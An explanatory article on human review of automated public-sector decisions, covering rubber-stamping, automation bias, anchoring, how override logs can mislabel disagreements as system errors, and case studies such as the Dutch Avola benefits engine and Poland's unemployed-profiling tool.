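# Rubber-stamping in human review of automated decisions, and how recorded errors bias later decisions

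## What does it mean for a person to oversee an automated decision?

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person can check and change what a computer system decides or proposes. Public bodies use it where software helps decide who receives a benefit, which families a child-protection worker visits, or which prisoners leave on parole. The software gives an official, called the reviewer, an automated output, which may be a score, a category, a flag, a draft or a proposed decision. The reviewer must approve, change or reject that output.

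Governments rely heavily on human review. Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found calls to limit decisions by machine alone and to preserve human discretion, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The amount of automated output that needs a reviewer keeps growing. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that US states increasingly use AI to manage these programmes and reduce caseloads, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. Michigan uses a tool to examine food-assistance payments before issuing them, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The motive is partly financial, since most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to cover part of the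 cost of food assistance themselves, as Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent.

Human oversight can fail when the reviewer's approval becomes a formality. It can also do damage when an office records a reviewer's disagreement as proof that the system was wrong. Both problems are easier to see by following a single case.

### One application, from form to log

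Dutch municipalities use a rule engine called Avola to help decide applications for social assistance. It applies written rules to facts about a person and makes no statistical predictions. Rotterdam has used it since June 2022, according to *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. *Assess assistance application*, another entry, last changed in January 2026, covers its use in the Leiden region.

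The applicant first logs in with DigiD, the national login for government services, and fills in a questionnaire. An employee then checks the answers. At this stage a person can change the result by correcting a wrong income or address, but only with information that the file may lack. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola in one unnamed Dutch city with eight participants from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups. One of the ombudsman's staff pointed out that the official records used for the check could also be out of date.

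Avola then applies its rules and produces advice. The human choices that matter at this stage were made earlier, when someone turned the Participation Act, the Dutch law on social assistance, into rules that a computer can run. A caseworker who thinks a rule is wrong cannot rewrite it during a case, because that requires a change request and a developer who acts on it.

The caseworker sees a report with the advice, how Avola applied the law to the applicant's data, and the data that determined the advice. This is much more than a score, and someone who knows benefit law could follow it step by step. But both register entries also state that only incorrect information can cause wrong advice, even though they describe the tool as an interpretation of the Act, which could itself be wrong. A caseworker who believes this statement has a reason to recheck the data but no reason to recheck the interpretation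 of the law.

The caseworker then makes the decision and is not bound by Avola's advice. A decision that departs from the advice is an override. To override well, the caseworker needs a reason to doubt the advice, enough competence to form another view, time to do so, and the authority to act on that view instead. Otherwise, according to the register entries, wrong advice may mislead the caseworker into refusing a benefit.

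The municipality then writes to the applicant. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, calls for explanations clear enough that people can understand, review and challenge a decision. The reason is practical as well as principled, because the applicant is often the only person who knows for certain that a fact in the file is false, and may not know to correct it if the letter leaves out the decisive facts.

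The last step is to keep an override log, which stores each override with any reasons and error labels attached. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that organisations record and analyse every override, and that they audit a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10 percent, covering both positive and negative outcomes. It also recommends using users' feedback in retraining or system updates. Once that happens, a caseworker's decision about one applicant starts to affect how the office handles later applicants.

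Oversight in the Dutch city looked more limited in practice. De Troya and colleagues found that Avola's developer received incident reports, but a civil society participant could not tell whether these contained caseworkers' assessments of individual cases or only technical logs. The municipality did not track error metrics, and its impact assessment acknowledged that errors happen but treated them as too marginal to quantify. No caseworkers took part in the study, and the researchers constructed its scenarios of failed review, so it identifies weak points but does not measure how often they lead to failure.

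### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues reduce the requirements to four conditions. *Causal power* means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. *Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and follow it through, which a tired or inattentive person may not manage. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk. The caseworker's authority falls under causal power, while information and competence fall under epistemic access. Time is not on the list, but a reviewer needs it to learn what the case requires and to act on it.

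Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for missing another. A senior caseworker with full authority to overrule Avola cannot correct an outdated income figure that looks ordinary on the screen. A junior caseworker who notices the error cannot correct it either if a manager has to agree and never does.

Causal power is the easiest condition to fake. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. Britain's exam grading in 2020 came close to this. The regulator, Ofqual, standardised school grades with an algorithm, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

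The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS gives the example of a photograph of someone driving. A reviewer can confirm almost at once that it shows a driver, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. Benefit cases involve both kinds of question. A reviewer can quickly check whether a payslip matches a figure on the form, but deciding whether two people who share a home form a single household takes longer. A flat quota of minutes per file will tend to leave too little time for cases that need this kind of judgement.

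### Every case, on appeal, or the system as a whole

With Avola, a person decides every application. Writers usually call this having a human "in the loop". In other arrangements, the system's decision takes effect and a person steps in only if somebody appeals, or people "on the loop" supervise the system's overall behaviour without deciding individual cases.

Each arrangement catches different mistakes. A reviewer who sees one file at a time can notice that an applicant's rent is wrong, but is unlikely to notice that the system errs more often for one group than for another. In review on appeal, the applicant can point to the error, but errors are missed when people don't complain, and people whom the system overpaid have little reason to. Who hears the complaint also matters. In the city that de Troya and colleagues studied, it goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. Supervisors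 of the whole system can see patterns, though usually after the decision letters have gone out.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a tool that transcribes applicants' speech and evaluates their suitability, but makes more transcription errors for some applicants than for others. Real-time overseers can ignore the evaluation and assess the applicant themselves. Systemic overseers can warn the other overseers and stop the module. Compliance overseers can also stop it, and can propose ways to repair the unfairness. Real-time overseers are the only ones who can help the current applicant, but they depend on the other two to protect later applicants.

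Even among people who look at every case, there is a large difference between deciding and merely being able to stop things. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, make it precise with the idea of an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can pause and put a question to an outside source. Here the source is the person, whom they treat as a function from questions to answers. A question counts as a *real query* only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. This gives three set-ups:

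- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The machine would compute the same output whoever sat at the desk, and the person can only let it through or halt it.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result.
- In *involved interaction* there is more than one, possibly without any fixed limit, as person and machine pass the work back and forth.

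Avola's caseworkers fit endpoint action because they make the decision. If they could only accept the advice or halt the process, they would be trivial monitors, and a halted application is not much better than a refusal for someone waiting for money. But the scheme classifies a system's design, so a caseworker who approves every report unread is still answering a real query. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to establish that a person in the loop will do anything meaningful.

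### What the person is there for

Whether a reviewer is doing the job well depends on what the job is, and policymakers often leave that open. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles. A person may be there to correct the system by fixing factual errors, adapting a generally sound answer to an unusual case, or countering bias. A person may also provide resilience by taking over or shutting the system down when it malfunctions. Others are there to give reasons for a decision, to respect the dignity of the person it affects, or to be accountable for it. A person may also be there to slow the process down, to preserve a job, or to link the system to its users. The ninth role is the stand-in, whose presence shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

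One person can fill several of these roles at once, but they require different things. An office that wants a caseworker to correct errors has to provide the case file, legal training and enough time. It needs only a name and a signature to have someone bear responsibility, even though the two jobs look the same on paper.

Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may fairly answer for a decision if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without those, the reviewer becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome that others determined. Sterz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from philosophy. They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an employer who withholds them weakens its own case for blaming the reviewer. Chiodo and colleagues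 sort the failures of systems with human reviewers into those of the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside circumstances, and only the human failures lie with the reviewer.

### Approval without judgement, and errors nobody verified

A reviewer who is supposed to correct a system's errors can fail in two ways. An *omission error* is failing to notice something because the system did not flag it. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output. Suppose a tool flags suspicious food-assistance payments and staff open only the flagged files. A careful reviewer can prevent commission errors by rejecting false flags. But if the state underpays a household and the tool doesn't flag it, the reviewer never sees the file. The error doesn't appear in an override log either, because nobody overrode anything.

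Michigan's unemployment agency is a severe example of commission errors. Its MiDAS system accused people of fraud and took their tax refunds and wages, in many cases without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer took part. The two percentages come from different sets of cases, so the gap between them doesn't reliably measure the effect of review. But a 44 percent error rate with human review is damning on its own, and after a class action the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination, the same arrangement that had produced that error rate.

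The audit does not show what those reviewers did with each file. Some may have studied the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion, which is different from *rubber-stamping*, or approving automated outputs without an independent judgement of the case. The term describes how the reviewer reached the decision, so even a correct approval can be a rubber stamp. The EDPS argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated, which some writers call "quasi-automation". High volume makes rubber-stamping more likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates in-the-loop control as the strongest form but also the slowest, and warns that it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput".

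The most visible outward sign of oversight is the *override rate*, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the system's output. A caseworker who departs from the advice in six of 200 applications has an override rate of 3 percent, which could mean that the system is accurate or that the caseworker has stopped reading. The EDPS checklist suggests measuring both override frequency and error detection rate. The error detection rate is much harder to obtain because somebody has to establish which outputs were wrong.

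An override does not by itself show that the system was wrong. Suppose Avola advises refusing a benefit and the caseworker grants it. Avola may have used an old income figure, its advice may have been right under the general rule while the caseworker made a justified exception for unusual circumstances, or its advice may have been right and the caseworker misread the law. All three cases can produce the same log entry, and if the form offers only a box for "system error", all three will carry that label. A mistake becomes an adjudicated error only when a check separate from the reviewer's disagreement finds the output wrong. Without that check, a colleague who consults the log before the next case, or an engineer who uses it to revise the rules, is treating one caseworker's opinion as a confirmed finding.

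## Why do reviewers defer to a machine's output?

Psychologists first studied deference to machines in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring that pilots used to do. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), put volunteers in a flight simulator and counted their mistakes. Some had a computer aid that watched for events and told them what to do, and the others had only their instruments. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that half of the 80 student volunteers flew with the aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

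Each student steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. The researchers warned students with the aid that it could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six.

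The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 81 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who thought it erred more often tended to make fewer mistakes, so trust had some influence. But the error counts can't show whether a student who pressed the wrong button believed the computer over the gauge or never looked at the gauge.

### Four ways to end up agreeing

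Suppose a system proposes refusing a benefit because the applicant earns too much, and the caseworker approves the refusal even though a recent payslip in the file shows a lower income. The caseworker may have read the payslip but assumed that an officially approved computer had better data. This is an *authority effect*, the extra weight people give to an output because its source seems expert, objective or officially endorsed. Or the caseworker may never have opened the payslip because the proposed decision seemed to settle the matter. This is *automation bias*, relying on an automated output instead of checking other available evidence.

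*Anchoring* is the pull of a first number on later estimates. If the system puts an overpayment at 4,000 euros, a caseworker who then works through the bank statements may arrive at 3,600, while a colleague who never saw the figure would arrive at 2,500. This can happen even when the caseworker checks everything and has no special respect for computers. *Fading attention* develops more slowly. A caseworker opens every payslip in the first week but stops after several hundred correct outputs. Automation bias can also lead a caseworker to leave payslips unopened, but it can do so from the first case.

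Because a single approval looks the same under all four mechanisms, researchers have to vary something to tell them apart.

| Mechanism | What the researcher varies | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority effect | The label on identical advice (algorithm, expert, stranger), with the contrary evidence in plain view | People follow the advice more under one label |
| Automation bias | Whether people receive an output at all, while logging which documents they open | People with an output open fewer documents and miss errors that others catch |
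| Anchoring | The number itself, including one that people know to be random, and whether they see it before making their own estimate | Estimates move towards the number, and less so when people estimate first |
| Fading attention | How often the system is right, with identical errors planted early and late | People check less and miss more as the run of correct outputs grows |

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, draw a similar distinction between not looking and not believing, but call both automation bias. In the "weak" form, a person follows the system without consulting available evidence. In the "strong" form, which is close to the authority effect, the person has looked at the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. They treat the weak form as negligence and the strong form as a surrender of the person's own judgement. They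 exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, since a reviewer who had no time to look was not showing a bias.

The remedy depends on whether the reviewer has looked at the evidence. A caseworker who never opened the payslip needs a reason to open it, but putting the payslip on the screen won't help one who has already read and dismissed it.

### Does advice carry more weight when it comes from an algorithm?

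In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested this with 2,854 people in three Dutch studies. Participants acted as board members of a high school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told a random subset of participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and told the rest that consultants had. Everyone read that the score had proved 95 percent accurate. The two sources always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation.

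In the first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5 percent of participants dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9 percent when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. About eight in ten participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead.

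Alon-Barkat and Busuioc present this as a test of automation bias and report no evidence of it. But their design is a better test of the authority effect, because they printed the score and the written evaluation side by side in one table. Participants could see the contrary evidence without opening a file, so the study could not have detected a habit of leaving files unopened.

Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which 75 percent of pilots shut down the wrong engine on the advice of an automated checklist, compared with 25 percent of those who used a traditional one. Skitka later turned a similar emergency into a written scenario for 70 students. The computer indicated a problem in one engine, the gauges indicated a problem in the other, and the students knew how reliable each source was. Over 18 choices, they showed no overall preference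 for the computer and mostly followed the more reliable source. A scenario about a car with an engine warning gave the same average result. Skitka concluded that people who follow a wrong instruction have usually failed to check the other evidence, rather than considered and rejected it.

The average results in the aircraft scenario masked differences between students, some of whom consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges. An office could likewise contain both kinds of reviewer and show no bias overall.

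The label on advice can still affect whether people follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players saw a stranger's earlier choices, then decided whether to cooperate with the stranger. Among players who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice and 44 percent did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The results may differ from those of the Dutch studies because Klingbeil's players had weaker competing evidence. They had only their own reading of a few past moves, whereas the Dutch participants had a professional's written opinion.

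### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also defer more readily to advice because it fits a stereotype they already hold. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. In their second study, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent when she had a Dutch one.

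The difference was significant on the planned one-sided test (p = 0.042) but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083). It also came mostly from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group the figures were 12.9 percent for the Moroccan name and 6.2 percent for the Dutch one, compared with 11.6 and 10.6 percent in the algorithm group. The two gaps did not differ significantly. The study therefore gives some evidence of selective adherence to advice in general, but very little that an algorithm makes it worse.

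The third study involved 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, by 4.8 to 8.6 percent. They were also less likely to dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name, by 5.0 to 8.3 percent.

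Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both results mainly to the scandal, which a third of the participants mentioned when asked for an example of algorithms in government. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the figures were 6.9 percent for the algorithm and 8.8 percent for the consultants, a smaller gap that was no longer significant. But participants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey from a panel linked to the government. And since the researchers surveyed no civil servants before the scandal, they could not separate the effect of being a civil servant from the effect of the survey's timing.

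### Loose adherence can still pass on bias

Reviewers can follow a system only loosely and still absorb its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay money to a lender. They then trained models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as inputs, and the "fair" ones left them out.

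Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from a fair system, advice from a generic system, or no advice. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those who got advice which kind of system it came from, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one, but did not follow either very closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, not much above chance. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, and report no automation bias.

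The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, professionals favoured women over men. With the fair system they favoured neither, and with the generic system, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic system also led them to choose fewer Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. A small push in the same direction across thousands of choices was enough to reverse the result for women, even though the override rate alone would have suggested that these professionals were highly independent.

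The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI. This is evidence against the worry that people use an algorithm as cover for prejudices they would otherwise restrain. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

### When disagreeing takes more effort

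Even a little extra work can make people more likely to accept a machine's suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the values themselves so that they could control the errors. Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.

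Workers who had to supply the right value rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, but they also changed fewer correct suggestions to wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for the others, and the researchers found no difference once they controlled for other factors. More deference therefore doesn't always mean lower accuracy. In a benefits office, though, the two kinds of error don't fully offset each other, because a family that wrongly loses its income gains nothing when the caseworker leaves someone else's correct payment alone.

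Beck and colleagues also tested whether first impressions affected workers' later decisions. Half of the workers saw three correct suggestions at the start and half saw three wrong ones, but this made no difference to how they handled the remaining seven. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied more on a system and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Three correct suggestions may be too few to produce the complacency of a caseworker who has seen hundreds of correct outputs.

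The experiment provides little evidence on whether attention fades over a longer run. Workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one, but they may have been getting faster with practice, and the later tables were different. The researchers had no record of the order in which each worker saw the later tables, so they could not track accuracy from one to the next. In the Dutch school studies, each person made only one decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that deference could grow as people repeatedly use a system that performs well, and call for experiments to test this.

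Beck's workers may have looked carefully and still missed many errors because they knew too little to recognise them, rather than because they deferred to the machine. They caught 82 percent of misspelled or invented values and about 77 percent of values taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for counting emissions, they caught only 31 percent. Similarly, urging a caseworker to be more sceptical will not help much if they can spot a wrong income figure but not a wrong reading of benefit law.

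Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of it let more errors through and were less accurate. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the workers may explain part of this. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect.

Anchoring is harder to separate from other causes. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people anchored more on AI suggestions when they had little time. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a later experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, an expert abandoned an independent assessment for the AI's contrary figure, which improved 29 estimates and made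 38 worse. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. These experts had already formed their own view, so anchoring on the first number they saw cannot fully explain the switches. Trust in the AI or doubt about their own estimate probably played a part.

### Do written reasons help people disagree?

Giving reviewers reasons along with the output might help, since a bad reason ought to be easier to spot than a bad score. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, first released as a working paper in 2024. In their field experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation without an explanation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Harvard's D3 research institute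 counted 72 experts and 156 non-experts among the evaluators and identified the model as GPT-4, which is far behind current systems.

Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19 percent more likely to side with its recommendation than those without it, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written reasons increased compliance further but did not improve decisions compared with the recommendation alone. Evaluators complied most when the reasons were persuasive and consistent, which suggests that they took coherence as a sign that the recommendation was right.

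An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), used mouse movements to measure how closely evaluators engaged with the AI's advice to fail a submission on objective criteria. Those who engaged more closely overrode the advice more often, particularly when it came with written reasons. The newest version is more pessimistic, according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026). It finds that recommendations improve decisions only when they come without written reasons, and that the reasons suppress "productive overrides", or correct rejections of bad advice.

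Both findings could be true. An evaluator who reads a rationale closely can find its flaws, while one who skims it feels that somebody has already checked. But nobody assigned evaluators to read closely, so those who did may have been more doubtful to begin with. The standard of correctness was also the opinion of a separate expert panel, which is less objective than a payslip, so an evaluator who disagreed with the panel about a promising invention was not necessarily wrong.

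The type of explanation probably matters a good deal. A caseworker can check Avola's report step by step against the file, but a persuasive paragraph about why an applicant seems ineligible offers much less to check. As Wright notes, a language model can write a fluent rationale that does not reflect how it reached the recommendation.

Explanations can also increase disagreement when they reveal something the reviewer objects to. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants played loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical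 decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports on research with primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations might have done more harm than good in some situations.

### When deference is the sensible choice

A serious objection to treating deference as a problem is that reviewers ought to defer to a system that is right more often than they are. Skitka's first experiment gives this objection some support. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid itself was right on 88, so the students who had it did about as well as they would have by always obeying it.

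Suppose, as a made-up example, that a system proposes the right decision in 940 of 1,000 benefit applications, and a caseworker working alone would get 800 right. If their errors are unrelated and the only choices are to grant or refuse, they will disagree in 236 cases, and the system will be right in 188 of those. Approving every proposal would produce 940 correct decisions, 140 more than if the caseworker always followed their own judgment.

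But a caseworker can also override selectively. Suppose that in 50 of the 1,000 cases a document in the file contradicts a figure the system used, and that the system's proposal is wrong in 40 of those 50. The caseworker can find these cases only by opening the files. Overriding the system in just these cases corrects 40 errors and introduces 10, which brings the number of correct decisions to 970. That is more than either the system or the caseworker would get right alone, even though the caseworker is much less accurate overall.

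The decision should therefore depend on the chance, *q*, that the output is wrong given the evidence in this particular case. If wrongly refusing a benefit does harm *L* and wrongly granting one does harm *G*, the expected harm of approving a proposed refusal is *qL*, and the expected harm of overriding it is (1 − *q*)*G*. Overriding is better when *q* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If a wrong refusal is three times as harmful as a wrong grant, the caseworker should override once the chance of error exceeds one in four. Even if a system is right 94 percent of the time overall, its chance of error can easily be higher than that in a case where a payslip contradicts it.

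Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its training data contain too few gig workers, but defers anyway because the AI has generally been accurate. That reasoning is poor because the AI's record mostly concerns other kinds of applicant. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they cannot verify in a reasonable amount of time.

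The objection also holds only if accuracy is all that matters. In the Commission experiment, the generic models were about 91 or 92 percent accurate on the data used to develop them, compared with 84.5 percent for the fair models. The generic models were more accurate partly because they used gender and nationality, so a reviewer who deferred to the most accurate system available would have deferred to the discriminatory one.

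A reviewer is justified in relying on a system only if they have some reason to think it is dependable in cases like this one, and if they look at any easy-to-check evidence that could show otherwise. A caseworker can accept Avola's arithmetic without redoing it and still compare the income figure with the payslip. Skitka's students were not justified in following the incorrect instructions, because they had the gauges and map in front of them and knew these were always right.

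Attempts to make people check a machine's output have had mixed results. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that adding a second crew member did not make students less likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions or to miss events it failed to announce. Neither did putting the word "Verify" next to every instruction, or telling students that they must check. Students who had learned about these two kinds of error, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the standard training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

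A reviewer who relies on the system for good reason and one who fails to look at the evidence will approve the same proposals as long as the system is right. Their decisions differ when it makes a mistake, such as proposing a refusal that the payslip contradicts.

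## How do workplaces make disagreement with the system costly?

Even when a caseworker has read the payslip and concluded that a proposed refusal is wrong, an office can make rejecting it much harder than approving it. Most experiments on deference leave this out, because their participants had no supervisor, no queue of waiting clients and no permanent record of the times they departed from the advice. Counsellors in Polish job centres had all three between 2014 and 2019, when they used software to sort unemployed people into three groups.

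### How Poland sorted its unemployed

Polish job centres had little help to give out. In 2011, fewer than 13 of every 100 registered unemployed people received training, subsidised work, business grants or similar support (known as active labour market programmes). About 90 percent of those registered belonged to a group with legal priority, so in practice staff chose who got a place. Policymakers criticised these choices as arbitrary and inconsistent across regions, and presented a scoring tool as the objective alternative, according to the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018).

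The tool had 24 questions. The software filled in eight of them from the jobseeker's file, including those on age, sex, education, disability and time out of work. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and ticked answers from fixed lists. The jobseeker never saw these lists, because the ministry advised counsellors to conceal them in case people gave false answers to get more help. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points. The software, which used no machine learning, added up the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter it, compared the totals with fixed cut-offs and proposed one of three profiles.

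The profile determined what help a person could apply for. *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych*, a legal study of the scheme by Kuba and Staszewska (2022), sets out what the law allowed in each profile. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, gives the share of people in each profile.

| Profile | "Employment potential" | Share of the unemployed | Access to help |
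|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | 2 to 5 percent | Job placement, with other help such as training or a grant to start a business only in justified cases |
| II | Average | About two thirds | The full range of services and programmes, if the job centre had the money |
| III | Lowest | About 30 percent | None of the regular programmes, only special programmes or outsourced services that few job centres offered |

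People could not easily avoid being sorted. Kuba and Staszewska note that anyone who refused profiling lost their official unemployed status, which came with free public health insurance.

Counsellors had good reasons to doubt the results. The ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60 percent of people in profile II and split the rest equally between the other two profiles. It later raised the target for profile II to 70 percent. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"), found that the tool did not meet basic methodological standards. The profiles appeared to describe people's chances of finding work, but nobody had estimated those chances. AlgorithmWatch reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office judged the tool ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because its scoring treated women differently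 from men and made single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in profile III.

### Fewer than one change in a hundred

The counsellor had the final say and could accept the proposed profile without explanation, but had to type a justification to change it. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered all changes.

Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases, according to a 2015 ministry letter that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. AlgorithmWatch puts the early rate at just under 1 percent. Later figures were higher but still below 4 percent.

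According to the same letter, 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew about the option and were willing to use it occasionally. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people. If each person was profiled once, a rate of 0.58 percent comes to between one and two changes per counsellor. If all counsellors had been equally likely to change a profile, about 74 percent would have changed at least one. The lower figure of 49.3 percent suggests that some changed several profiles and others never changed any, although uneven caseloads could account for part of the difference. AlgorithmWatch also describes large local differences, with the computer in effect making the decision in many areas and staff elsewhere treating the profile as one part of a broader assessment.

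Lack of time was one reason for the low rate. One understaffed job centre processed 60 to 70 people a day, at about seven minutes each. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions. At that pace, a counsellor who spent five minutes writing a justification used up the time for another person's interview.

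Fear of scrutiny also discouraged staff from changing profiles. They worried about repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change, according to AlgorithmWatch, and the ministry could inspect the changes too. The policy was also ambiguous, because the ministry described the tool as advisory but wanted job centres to standardise their decisions more. Counsellors were therefore allowed to change a profile, but doing so added to the variation that the reform was meant to reduce. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics and concluded that the reluctance to override depended on context, including the policy and how the workplace was organised.

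The one explicit reason the ministry's handbook gave counsellors for changing a profile was a sense that the jobseeker's attitude did not match their answers. This was an instruction to be suspicious of the jobseeker, and it was little help to a counsellor who believed the jobseeker and doubted the formula.

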